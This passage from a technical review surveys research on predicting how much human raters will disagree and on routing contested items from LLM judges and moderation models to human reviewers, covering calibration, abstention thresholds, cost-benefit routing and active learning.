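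Ni and colleagues also trained two encoders, small language models that read text but do not write it, to predict the share of raters who would say yes. The encoders had higher variance correlations than any prompted model on four of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Best trained encoder | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 |
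| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The last row is the most relevant to AI oversight and the least encouraging. Its correlation of 0.23 means the forecasts account for about 5 percent of the variation in how much raters disagreed. It is also the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. Some of the shortfall comes from having only a few raters per item. The encoders may have failed here because they are too small to judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct.

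Adding five rated examples to the prompt and using larger models both had mixed results. The examples usually improved forecasts for hate speech but increased the distance in every comparison on chatbot preferences. Larger models generally had higher variance correlations, but size helped less on highly contested items and made forecasts worse for negative emotion.

### Other tasks and newer models

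A public competition offers more evidence on how prompted models compare with trained ones. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams that predicted how raters would label new items. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another.

Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) came close to simply asking in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*. Without any training, they had Qwen3-32B guess the distribution of ratings for each item ten times and averaged the guesses. Their entry ranked fifth overall. On irony, a single guess missed the share of raters who called an item ironic by an average of 26 percentage points, the same error as a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. Averaging ten guesses reduced the error only to 24 points. Since the baseline cannot rank items, a low average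 error does not guarantee that a forecast would help decide which items need more review.

Ruiz and colleagues also had a second model grade the reasoning behind each guess and kept the highest-graded guess. This was no better than taking one guess, although the technique works well in mathematics. Picking the best guess every time would have cut the error on irony to 11 points, so the ten guesses often included a good one that the grader failed to identify. The guesses also varied more on items where they were less accurate. A developer could use that variation as a sign of the model's uncertainty about the raters, separate from the split it predicts.

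The top two entries gave language models examples of each rater's earlier labels, had them predict that rater's label for the new item, and counted the predictions. The winning team found that the examples greatly improved its results, while demographic details made almost no difference. It had also trained its model on the competition data. The third-place entry, a trained encoder, had the lowest errors on the two smallest datasets. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test forecasts for a new group of raters.

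The problem with sampling remains in newer models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 2,000 GoEmotions comments and all 28 emotion categories. The entropy of a model's answers correlated with the entropy of the human labels at 0.20 to 0.24. The correlation for a trained encoder was 0.47, although some of the test comments may have been in the encoder's training data.

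Making the models' answers more random did not help much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the correlation for the open model Qwen3-8B from 0.11 to 0.21 but left GPT-5.4-mini's at about 0.21. Inoshita and colleagues then used human labels to correct each model's tendency to overuse or underuse particular emotions. The best correction brought three of the models 12 to 14 percent closer to the human distributions, but they were still much further away than the encoder.

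Stated forecasts from newer models can be poor as well. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested gpt-5.6-terra on ChaosNLI, a dataset of short texts in which 100 people judged, for most items, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The error in the model's predicted distributions was three times as large as sampling noise would explain.

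In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) used ChaosNLI to test how long reasoning changes a forecast. They measured the probability that seven open reasoning models gave each possible answer before and after reasoning. Reasoning moved the probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of 21 tests, which tempers Ni and colleagues' warning about reasoning models. They then gave each model reasoning written by another model. On one part of ChaosNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy but only 9 percent of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the human distribution. The choice of model reading the text explained 83 percent of the variation in that match. Reasoning mostly determined which answer ranked first, and the model's earlier training determined how much probability the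 other answers received. Longer reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to produce good forecasts of how raters will split.

### Five points of view from one model

A panel of prompts can build conflicting priorities into the forecast. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Escalate*, using 1,000 items from a hate-speech collection that keeps each rater's label. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano five prompts, each emphasizing a different priority: harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. For each prompt, the model produced a verdict (keep or remove), a written justification and a confidence score.

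Their method checks whether at least four of the five verdicts match and whether the justifications are similar. To measure similarity, it converts each justification into an embedding and averages the similarity of the ten possible pairs. Wawer and Chudziak set the cutoff for similarity using 200 separate items. The two checks sort items into four states:

- Similar justifications and the same verdict suggest a clear case that a machine can decide.
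- Different justifications and the same verdict suggest that the decision holds up from several points of view.
- Different justifications and different verdicts suggest missing context, ambiguity or noise.
- Similar justifications and different verdicts suggest a conflict of values, which makes the item a strong candidate for human review.

One post in the last group complained that an unnamed group had lost touch with reality and was destroying what others had built. The justifications mentioned the same features, including degrading language and a political context, but the prompts on harm and community norms led to "remove" and those on free expression and the law led to "keep." Human raters also disagreed strongly about the post. Wawer and Chudziak caution that the missing conversation around the post could explain the split just as well as a conflict of values.

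The study measured human disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings, rescaled to 0–1, and counted the top quarter of items as contested. Its method identified these items with an AUROC of 0.72. The entropy of the five verdicts alone scored 0.66, the differences among the justifications alone scored 0.68, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.61. With 250 contested items, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the method's advantage over stated confidence is clear, but its advantage over justifications alone is less certain. A classifier trained on 200 items with human ratings scored 0.73, so the method did about as well without that training.

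The gain depended on the prompts having different points of view. When all five prompts were identical, the method did no better than the measure based on justifications alone. With varied prompts, the method kept its advantage when Wawer and Chudziak replaced GPT-5.4-Nano with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3.

Their interpretation of the four states has less support. The table gives the number of items in each state and the average human disagreement.

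| | Similar justifications | Different justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree | 41 items, 0.59 | 197 items, 0.34 |
| Verdicts differ | 127 items, 0.81 | 635 items, 0.73 |

Most of the difference comes from the verdicts. Human disagreement averages 0.74 when the verdicts differ and 0.38 when they agree. Items with similar justifications and different verdicts have the highest average, as the scheme predicts, but only by 0.08.

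The 41 items in the top left are supposed to be the safest to automate, but raters disagreed about them much more than about the 197 items beside them, so a router that followed the scheme would automate the wrong group first. The gap of 0.25 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be about three standard errors even if the scores in both groups were as spread out as a scale from 0 to 1 allows. One possible explanation is that similar justifications reflect the model's default reading of a post, which the prompts failed to change, whereas a case may be clear if five different arguments lead to the same verdict.

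The similarity results are also hard to interpret. In both rows of the table, similar justifications go with more human disagreement. But across all the items, Wawer and Chudziak report that human disagreement tends to be higher when justifications are less similar, with a correlation of 0.38. Both results can be true only if the relationship changes direction at some level of similarity. A single similarity cutoff would then be a poor way to predict disagreement, and a cutoff that suits this dataset might not suit another.

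The prompts also produced differing verdicts on 762 of the 1,000 items, but only 250 items counted as contested. If a router had sent all 762 to human reviewers, at least two-thirds of those items would not have been contested by the study's definition. A review budget of 5 percent would cover only 50 items, fewer than half of those in the smaller disagreement state, so a router needs a score that ranks items within each state. Wawer and Chudziak report correlations within the states, which implies that they had such a score, but they do not give a formula for it.

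### Panels of different models

Prompting a model to imitate different people doesn't always produce varied answers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to predict experts' labels by giving a model each expert's writing and doctoral dissertation and telling it to imitate that person. The imitations varied little, while models from different companies differed much more. Wawer and Chudziak's prompts may have worked better because they told the model what to prioritize, rather than leaving it to infer a person's judgments from their writing.

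Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 ChaosNLI items to nine models from seven families and recorded when each one differed from the human majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

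k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence of human agreement than nine matching independent votes would be.

That calculation concerns the majority label, whereas *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how well a panel's votes match the full distribution of human labels. If a developer draws m human labels at random for each item, the expected squared error in the estimated distribution is proportional to 1/m. The paper uses this relationship to find how many human labels would give the same error as a panel of 32 models. On the three parts of ChaosNLI, the panel was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human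 labels per item. Adding more models with similar errors would not raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Three or four human labels per item might still cost more than the panel.

But a panel can estimate percentages poorly and still identify the items people disagree on. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested 13 models on yes/no labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three authors independently labeled the same texts, using the same instructions as the models. The models disagreed with one another substantially more on texts that the authors labeled differently. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review.

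Three coders with similar training can't represent a broad population, so this evidence is strongest for disputes about how to apply a rule. When the team clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among the human coders and between them and the more capable models. A split panel on something like the pest-control reply may therefore mean that the guidelines need revising.

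## How does a pipeline turn a forecast into a routing decision?

A forecast gives each item a score, but the pipeline also needs a rule for which scores are high enough to send an item to people. A developer can build that rule in six steps:

1. Score every item with the forecaster.
2. Collect several human ratings on a random set of items and check the scores against them.
3. Set a threshold, based either on how many reviews people can do or on how many errors the developer will tolerate.
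4. Send items above the threshold to people and accept the automatic verdict on the rest.
5. Record what the reviewers decided.
6. Check the scores against fresh ratings whenever the model, the guidelines or the raters change.

### Calibration and thresholds

Checking the scores against human ratings lets the developer calibrate them. Suppose the forecaster predicts for 200 items that 48 percent of rater pairs will differ, but only 30 percent do. The developer should read a score of 48 as 30 on similar items. But a small calibration set can make the scores worse. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested temperature scaling, a common correction that uses a single factor to make all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme. It fitted the factor on 32 or 64 judgments per task, then tested it on hundreds or thousands of new ones. On two of the three tasks, the corrected probabilities fit the new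 judgments worse than the raw ones did.

How much calibration matters depends on how the developer sets the threshold. If people can review 5 percent of items, the router only has to rank the items, and a correction like temperature scaling doesn't change the order of a yes/no judge's confidence scores. If the developer wants at most 10 percent of the accepted verdicts to be wrong, they need to know how the error rate changes with the score. The developer can fix the workload or the error rate, but not both. A harder batch of items leads to more errors among the accepted verdicts if the review budget is fixed, or a longer review queue if the error rate is fixed.

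When replies arrive continuously, a pipeline has to update its threshold to stay within a review budget. If 5 percent of last month's replies exceeded the threshold, reviewers received 500 of every 10,000. If a new model gives more borderline answers, 8 percent may exceed the same threshold, and reviewers will receive 800.

When the guidelines change, the forecaster can flag replies that raters no longer disagree about. If partial answers now count as refusals, for example, raters should mostly agree on replies like the pest-control one, but a forecaster trained on the old votes will keep flagging them. The developer can spot this in the reviewers' records, because the flagged replies will come back with unanimous votes. To find contested replies that the forecaster scored low, the developer also needs to send reviewers a random sample of replies to audit.

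### What 1,000 reviews can catch

A forecaster's accuracy is a poor measure of how well it uses reviewers' time. Kivlichan, Liu and Lin (2021) made this point about content moderation in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They proposed scoring the moderators and the model together, under a limit on how much the moderators can review.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the limit matters. A developer has 10,000 items, of which 2,500 are contested, and reviewers can look at 1,000. The forecaster's scores are normally distributed within each group, with the same standard deviation but a lower mean for the uncontested items. The two means are √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, so an AUROC of 0.72 puts them 0.82 standard deviations apart. The router lowers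 its threshold until exactly 1,000 items score above it.

| Forecaster | Contested cases among the 1,000 reviewed | Share of all contested cases caught | Contested cases left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (AUROC 0.5) | 250 | 10% | 2,250 |
| AUROC 0.58 | about 350 | 14% | about 2,150 |
| AUROC 0.72 | about 570 | 23% | about 1,930 |
| AUROC 0.78 | about 670 | 27% | about 1,830 |
| Perfect ranking | 1,000 | 40% | 1,500 |

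The three middle rows use AUROCs that real forecasters reached: simple text features on the HealthBench cases, the five-prompt panel on hate speech, and direct prediction on eye photographs. At 0.72, the router more than doubles the number of contested cases that reviewers see. But about 1,930 of the 9,000 unreviewed items are still contested, so a developer who treated all 9,000 as settled would be wrong about 21 percent of them. Before any routing, 25 percent of items were contested.

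Much of the shortfall comes from the small review budget, since even a perfect ranking would miss 60 percent of the contested cases. A larger budget would catch more of them, but with diminishing returns. With an AUROC of 0.72, catching half of the contested cases would take about 2,800 reviews, and catching 80 percent would take about 5,800.

### Adding the stakes

A predicted split shows how much people would differ about an item but not how much their difference matters. To include the stakes, a developer can estimate the expected benefit of reviewing each item:

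expected benefit = q × L − c

Here q is the chance that review would change the automatic verdict, L is the loss from leaving that verdict unchanged, and c is the cost of the review. For a contested item with no right answer, L is the harm from recording raters' disagreement as a settled verdict.

Suppose a review costs $5. Forty percent of raters would reject the judge's verdict on the pest-control reply, and a mistake there would slightly distort a refusal count, a loss of $2. Only 10 percent would reject its verdict on a second reply, about the dose of a medicine, but a mistake there could cost $200. If we use the share of dissenting raters as q, reviewing the first reply prevents an expected loss of $0.80 and reviewing the second prevents $20. Only the second review is worth $5, but a router that ranked the replies by predicted disagreement would send the first for review instead. The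 share of dissenters only roughly approximates q, because a panel that reviews a 60–40 case may confirm the verdict.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a content moderation router that estimates the chance that a language model's decision is wrong and weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a review. It therefore routes decisions by expected benefit and does not directly use disagreement among people.

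The language model answers each moderation question with one of four codes: no, yes, not enough evidence, or not settled by the guidelines. A second, much simpler model then predicts whether the answer is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities the language model gave its possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive codes. If the predicted chance of a correct answer is low, the item goes to a person. Bachar and colleagues also propose that items coded as lacking evidence go to senior reviewers and that items coded as not settled by the guidelines prompt a change in policy.

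The team tested the router on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, with GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the router distinguished correct decisions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best simple score based on the model's probabilities. It sent 148 decisions to people instead of 331, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38. The results on the videos were less consistent. For three of the nine language models, the router cost about as much as the best simple score.

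The reported costs, however, overstate the savings from escalation. Bachar and colleagues add the cost of an error when the router misses it and subtract the same amount when the router catches it, so each caught error improves the total twice. The text test contained 150 errors, which cost $127 if nobody reviews anything. Under their formula, a router that caught all 150 and sent nothing else to people would cost about −$46. The apparent saving of $173 is more than the errors cost.

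The published scores imply that 105 of the learned router's 148 reviews caught an error and that it missed 45 errors. At about $0.85 per missed error and $0.54 per review, its total cost is about $118, only 7 percent less than with no review at all. The best simple score costs about $207, more than no review. When both missed errors and reviews are counted, the learned router is still much better than the simple one, but it loses almost all of its advantage over having no router.

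The reason is that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error in this test, so it lowers the total cost only if the decision has more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong. The learned router was just above this break-even point, with 71 percent of its reviews catching an error, compared with 35 percent for the simple score. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, both routers would easily lower the total cost. The estimate of L can therefore matter as much as the quality of the forecast. Bachar and colleagues use fixed costs but acknowledge that real costs vary with severity and with the reviewer.

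### Tolerating a fixed rate of error

Other routers set a quality standard for the verdicts they accept and let the length of the queue vary. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents one for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. It accepts a verdict only if the judge is confident enough that people would agree.

The team computes the confidence score using "simulated annotators". They prompt the judge five times, each time with five sample judgments from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 50 percent and the confidence is low. The score therefore resembles a forecast of disagreement, though it is meant to predict whether the judge's verdict matches the human label. When GPT-4 Turbo judged general chatbot answers, the score separated verdicts that matched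 the human label from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the probability the judge gave its own verdict.

Jung and colleagues set the threshold using about 500 comparisons that people have already labeled. They start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how many verdicts pass and how many of those differ from the human label. They use the two counts to calculate an upper limit, at 90 percent confidence, on the true rate of disagreement with people. If the limit is below the target, they lower the threshold slightly and repeat the test. They stop when the limit rises above the target and keep the last threshold that passed.

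Suppose the target is at most 10 percent disagreement with the human label, and a threshold accepts 100 verdicts. If five of them differ from the human label, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9 percent and the threshold passes. If six differ, the limit is just over 10 percent and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is 6 percent. The margin between the observed rate and the limit protects against a calibration set that happens to be easy. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order also prevents the developer from trying hundreds and keeping one that passed by luck.

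The same method can set thresholds for a series of judges. Each comparison goes first to a cheap model, Mistral-7B. If it isn't confident enough, the comparison passes to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4 Turbo, and if none is confident, the system gives no verdict. In a test on conversations between chatbots and real users, the target was 85 percent agreement with people. The system gave verdicts on 63 percent of the comparisons, and only 17.5 percent of those verdicts came from GPT-4 Turbo. Across 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets, the verdicts met the target 91 percent of the time. With GPT-4 Turbo, the target was met only 54 percent of the time when the threshold was chosen to just meet it on the calibration set, with no margin.

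All three models are now far behind the best judges, but the method works with any judge. The length of the queue is a bigger problem. At that level of agreement, 37 percent of comparisons received no verdict, which would be about 3,700 items out of 10,000. A developer who can review only 1,000 items would have to accept a lower rate of agreement or leave many items undecided.

The guarantee of human agreement covers only the verdicts that the system accepts, and only as a group, so agreement could be 99 percent on cooking questions and 60 percent on political ones. With the settings above, about one calibration set in ten may produce a threshold that misses the target. The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating on answers from others, and the accepted verdicts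 still met the target more than 90 percent of the time. This result is reassuring about new models, but the test didn't cover new topics or answers written to fool the judge.

The guarantee's implications for contested cases depend on which human label the developer uses. If raters split 60–40 on every item and the judge always chose the majority's answer, the test would accept every item when it used majority labels and reject every item when it used one randomly chosen rater's label per item. Jung and colleagues used majority labels for summaries, which had several ratings each, and single labels for the chatbot conversations, which had one. Although a single rater's label looks like poorer data, it is the better choice for a router meant to find contested cases.

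The team also checked whether their system abstained on the comparisons that divide people. They collected three to five human ratings for each chatbot comparison and measured the share of raters who sided with the majority. That share averaged 90 percent for the comparisons the system accepted and 82 percent for those it abstained on. The difference is statistically significant but only about half the typical variation within each group, so the system must have accepted many contested comparisons.

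### Later routers based on confidence

Judges often favor an answer because of its position, which can make them confident for a bad reason. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses this by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a 90 percent chance of being better when it comes first but only 30 percent when it comes second, the average is 60 percent, which is close to an even split, so the judge will probably abstain. This score takes two runs of the judge instead of five, and in most tests it was clearly better than simulated annotators at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. With one 14-billion-parameter judge, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators.

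*SCOPE* also sets its threshold by a more permissive rule, which allows at most α × m − 1 errors among the m accepted calibration items, where α is the tolerated error rate. With 100 accepted items and a 10 percent target, the rule allows nine errors, whereas the test that Jung and colleagues use allows five. The rule's guarantee is weaker because it limits only the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The threshold from the particular set in use can therefore give an error rate above the target.

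With a 10 percent target, the average error rate in the main tests was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent. The share of verdicts accepted varied much more, from 25 percent for the weakest judge on one benchmark to 98 percent for a stronger judge on another. On the first benchmark, between 18 and 25 percent of verdicts with a stated probability above 0.9 were wrong, so a developer who accepted all of them would have missed the 10 percent target. Badshah and colleagues removed all ties before testing, so the reported error rates don't apply to pairs on which people see no winner, which a real stream of comparisons includes.

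*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah et al., 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, adds a web search before human review. Its judges decide whether answers to factual questions are correct. If a judge is uncertain, the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results, and asks again. Each attempt has its own threshold, and an item goes to a person only if the judge is still uncertain after the search. With one small judge and a tolerated error rate of 20 percent, the search raised the share of accepted verdicts from 7 to 82 percent on one set of questions. The search made the judge less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases, which the second threshold is meant to catch.

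A search would settle the question about an obscure date, but not whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. If the search runs before human review, a larger share of the items left for reviewers should be difficult for reasons other than a missing fact. The study doesn't show whether this happens, because it proposes the human step without carrying it out and takes most of its reference labels from an automatic grader.

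The paper offers some evidence on how long a threshold stays valid. The team repeated the searches about three months later for two sets of questions. Fewer than half of the top results were the same pages, but error rates stayed within their targets and the share of accepted verdicts changed by at most six percentage points.

### People and AI sharing the work of fact-checking

Unlike these tests, the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues measured what happened after a router sent items to people. The router used only the AI rater's confidence, sending people the 280 sentences on which it was 0.62 or lower. Their unassisted ratings brought accuracy on the full set of sentences to 89.3 percent. The team then tried to raise it further by giving the human raters help from the same AI.

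The study compared nine kinds of help with none. Without help, individual raters judged 69.3 percent of the 280 sentences correctly. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence judged 73.3 percent correctly. No other kind of help produced a clear gain. The fullest version, which added the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, helped raters when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. The evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences that the AI had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the others.

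In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3 percent, which is about 70 more correct labels than the AI produced alone. At roughly six ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, the reviews would take a little over 100 hours, or about an hour and a half for each label gained. Whether the improvement justifies that time depends on how much harm a wrong label would do.

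The gain may be slightly overstated, because the team chose 0.62 as one of the best thresholds on the same sentences they used to report the results. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

The benefit of help disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7 percent of the full set, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Showing them the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate. A threshold marks the point below which people do better than the AI, so developers should recalibrate it when people improve as well as when the model changes.

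### A moderation system that uses predicted disagreement

Routers that act on a forecast of rater disagreement are much rarer. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained one on online comments that at least ten people had rated. For each comment, a small language model predicts whether most raters would call it toxic and how much they would disagree. The disagreement score is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of raters who call the comment toxic, so a 60–40 split scores 0.8 and an even split scores 1.

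Both predictions come with a margin of error, which the team set using separate comments so that it would contain the true answer about 90 percent of the time. A comment goes to a moderator if the model is too uncertain to rule out either "toxic" or "not toxic," or if the upper end of the range for predicted disagreement is above a threshold that the moderator chooses.

The ranges are wide. In one typical version, each covers about 0.63 of the scale from 0 to 1, so a comment with a predicted disagreement of 0.3 could have almost any value from 0 to 0.62. Because every range in that version has the same width, using the upper end has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the prediction, and it doesn't change which comments come first.

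Using the classifier's uncertainty alone, the system found at most about 45 percent of the comments that the team counted as ambiguous, and it also flagged 28 percent of the others. With predicted disagreement added, it could find 85 percent of the ambiguous comments, but it then flagged about 56 percent of the others. At those rates, it would send about 6,300 items to reviewers in the illustration with 2,500 contested items out of 10,000. A better result from one variant is hard to trust. That variant found 95 percent of ambiguous comments while flagging 40 to 43 percent of the rest, but its flags had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.20 with actual disagreement, less than half the figure for several other versions.

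The comments were also unusual because the team kept only those with ten or more ratings. This raised the share of toxic comments from 8 to 39 percent, and most of the remaining comments had disagreement scores above 0.4. An ordinary stream has far more easy comments, so a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms. The test involved no moderators and measured whether the flags fell on ambiguous comments, not whether reviewing those comments led to better decisions.

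## Does spending more labels on contested cases pay off?

The simplest response to a flagged case is to collect more ratings of it. Whether the extra ratings are worth the money depends on the developer's goal, which could be to train a better model, measure how raters split, or decide what to do about the case itself. A rating that is very useful for one of these goals may add almost nothing to another. Most of the evidence comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which items to label next when labels are expensive.

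### Why the classic rule assumes one right answer

An active learning system starts with a few labeled items and a large pool of unlabeled ones. It trains a model on the labeled items, scores the rest by how useful a label would be, asks people to label the items with the highest scores, and retrains. The classic score is the entropy of the model's prediction, so people next label the items for which the model's predicted probabilities are closest to equal.

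Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, list three assumptions behind this procedure: every item has a single true label, the person labeling it always gives that label, and all items cost the same to label. These assumptions are reasonable when a model gives a photograph a 50 percent chance of showing a cat, and one label resolves the uncertainty. The pest-control reply, however, has no single true label. A model that predicts 60 percent of raters will call it a refusal may be exactly right, yet the prediction has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum. The classic rule would keep choosing the reply, even though more labels would not lower the entropy.

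*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which this happened. On a set of tweets labeled for moral content, the entropy rule kept selecting tweets whose raters had already disagreed. Early in training, the model's predictions of individual raters' labels got worse.

### Two items with the same entropy

The remedy is to separate two sources of uncertainty. For a yes/no question, let p be the true share of raters who would say yes, which the developer doesn't know, and let m be the average of the values of p that are still plausible. Then

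H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

H is entropy, so the left side is the total uncertainty about how the next rater will vote. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the splits that are still plausible. The second term is the epistemic part, the expected information that one more vote, y, gives about p.

Suppose 100 raters have voted on item A and split 50–50, while nobody has voted on item B. If every value of p was equally likely before the voting, the formula gives these results:

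| | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Estimated share of yes after one more yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A: 50 yes, 50 no | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 50.5% |
| Item B: no votes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 67% |

The entropy rule scores these items equally, although a vote on B provides about 40 times as much information as a vote on A. Ranking by the epistemic part would put B first. This method has been used since 2011 under the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), where "disagreement" refers to plausible versions of the model, not to raters.

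The best version of the epistemic score depends on the goal. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports good active learning results from a score based on whether plausible predictions differ about the most likely label. That score is zero if "refusal" is the most likely label in every prediction, even if its predicted share is 55 percent in some and 95 percent in others. It suits developers who want to predict the majority label, but not those who want to estimate the size of the minority.

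### Labels for training a better model

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé proposed an active learning system in 2023 that uses predicted rater disagreement to choose which items to label. As Gruber and colleagues describe it, the system first trains a model to predict the entropy of raters' labels, then requests labels where that prediction differs most from the entropy of the main model's own prediction. If both models predict a 50–50 split, the item is a low priority, even though raters are expected to disagree. If the main model is 95 percent sure of one answer (0.29 bits) but the predicted rater split is even (1 bit), the item goes to raters. The system learned more from its labels than one that chose items at random.

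Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, used a model with a separate output for each rater, a design introduced by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. Their system can therefore choose which rater to ask as well as which item to label. They tested it on the Gab posts described earlier and on 1,120 tweets about Brexit, each labeled for hate speech by the same six people. The model with separate outputs predicted rater disagreement much better than a single-output model, and predicted the majority label about as well as the best single-output model.

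Wang and Plank report that training on about 30 percent of the labels gave performance comparable to training on all of them. One selection rule reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 52.3, compared with 55.8 for the full set. But that comparison doesn't show how much choosing the labels carefully helped. On the Gab posts, there was no obvious difference between the selection rules, including random choice, in predicting the majority label. On the Brexit tweets, random choice was slightly better than the recommended rule at learning to predict disagreement. Much of the saving probably came from diminishing returns, since the last 70 percent of labels added little however the system chose the first 30 percent.

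In one of their preliminary tests, the system used the same number of labels either to ask every available rater about a few uncertain items or to ask one rater about each of many items. Asking every rater generally worked better.

Van der Meer and colleagues also chose raters, with the aim of representing minority views. Their most useful dataset, DICES, has 990 conversations with a chatbot, each rated for safety by about 73 people. The team compared four ways to choose the next rater for a conversation:

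- at random;
- the rater who had most often given the label that was rarest so far;
- the rater whose earlier items were least like this one;
- the rater who differed most from the others available.

They also ran ordinary active learning, which collected all the ratings for each item it chose. On DICES, this needed almost as many ratings as training on the full dataset. Asking one rater at a time saved 30 to 38 percent of the ratings and usually matched the raters' distribution slightly better. However, choosing both the conversation and the rater at random saved 37 percent. The batches were large enough to include every training conversation in each round, so the rule for choosing conversations could have little effect. The saving came from collecting ratings one at a time and stopping early, not from concentrating them on contested items. On two other datasets, with three or four ratings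 per item, choosing raters made little difference.

When the system chose the raters who differed most from the others, its predictions improved for the worst-modeled tenth of raters but got worse for the overall distribution. The predictions' average distance from those raters' labels fell from 0.45 to 0.37, while their distance from the overall distribution rose from 0.10 to 0.14. By the end of training, the entropy of the collected labels was at the right level (low, medium or high) for only 17 percent of conversations, compared with 64 percent when the system chose raters at random. This method might therefore suit a developer who wants to keep a minority from being ignored, but it doesn't suit one who wants to know how large the minority is.

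Older work examines whether the next label should go to a new item or to one that already has labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, described this as a choice between a cleaner training set and a larger, more varied one. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, gave a practical method that works with any classifier and automatically estimates when another label for an old item would be more informative than a first label for a new one. Their method treats disagreement as error, the opposite of Wang and Plank's view.

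Newer results cast doubt on whether active learning is worth the effort. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tested four selection rules, including entropy and BALD, on four language models, starting with 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. No rule reliably beat random choice. With human labels, the entropy rule's average F1 over the ten rounds was 0.658, compared with 0.647 for random choice.

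They then compared these savings with the savings from using a language model as the rater. GPT-5.2 labeled about 25,000 comments for $28. One classifier trained on those labels had an F1 of 0.771. The same classifier scored 0.726 with 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and 0.703 with 530 actively chosen human labels, which cost $44. GPT-5.2's labels were better than the 3,800 human labels for three of the four classifiers, and this result held when the team scored the classifiers against estimates of how raters split. The team had already filtered the comments by topic, which may have reduced the benefit of active learning, so its selection rules might perform better on an unfiltered stream.

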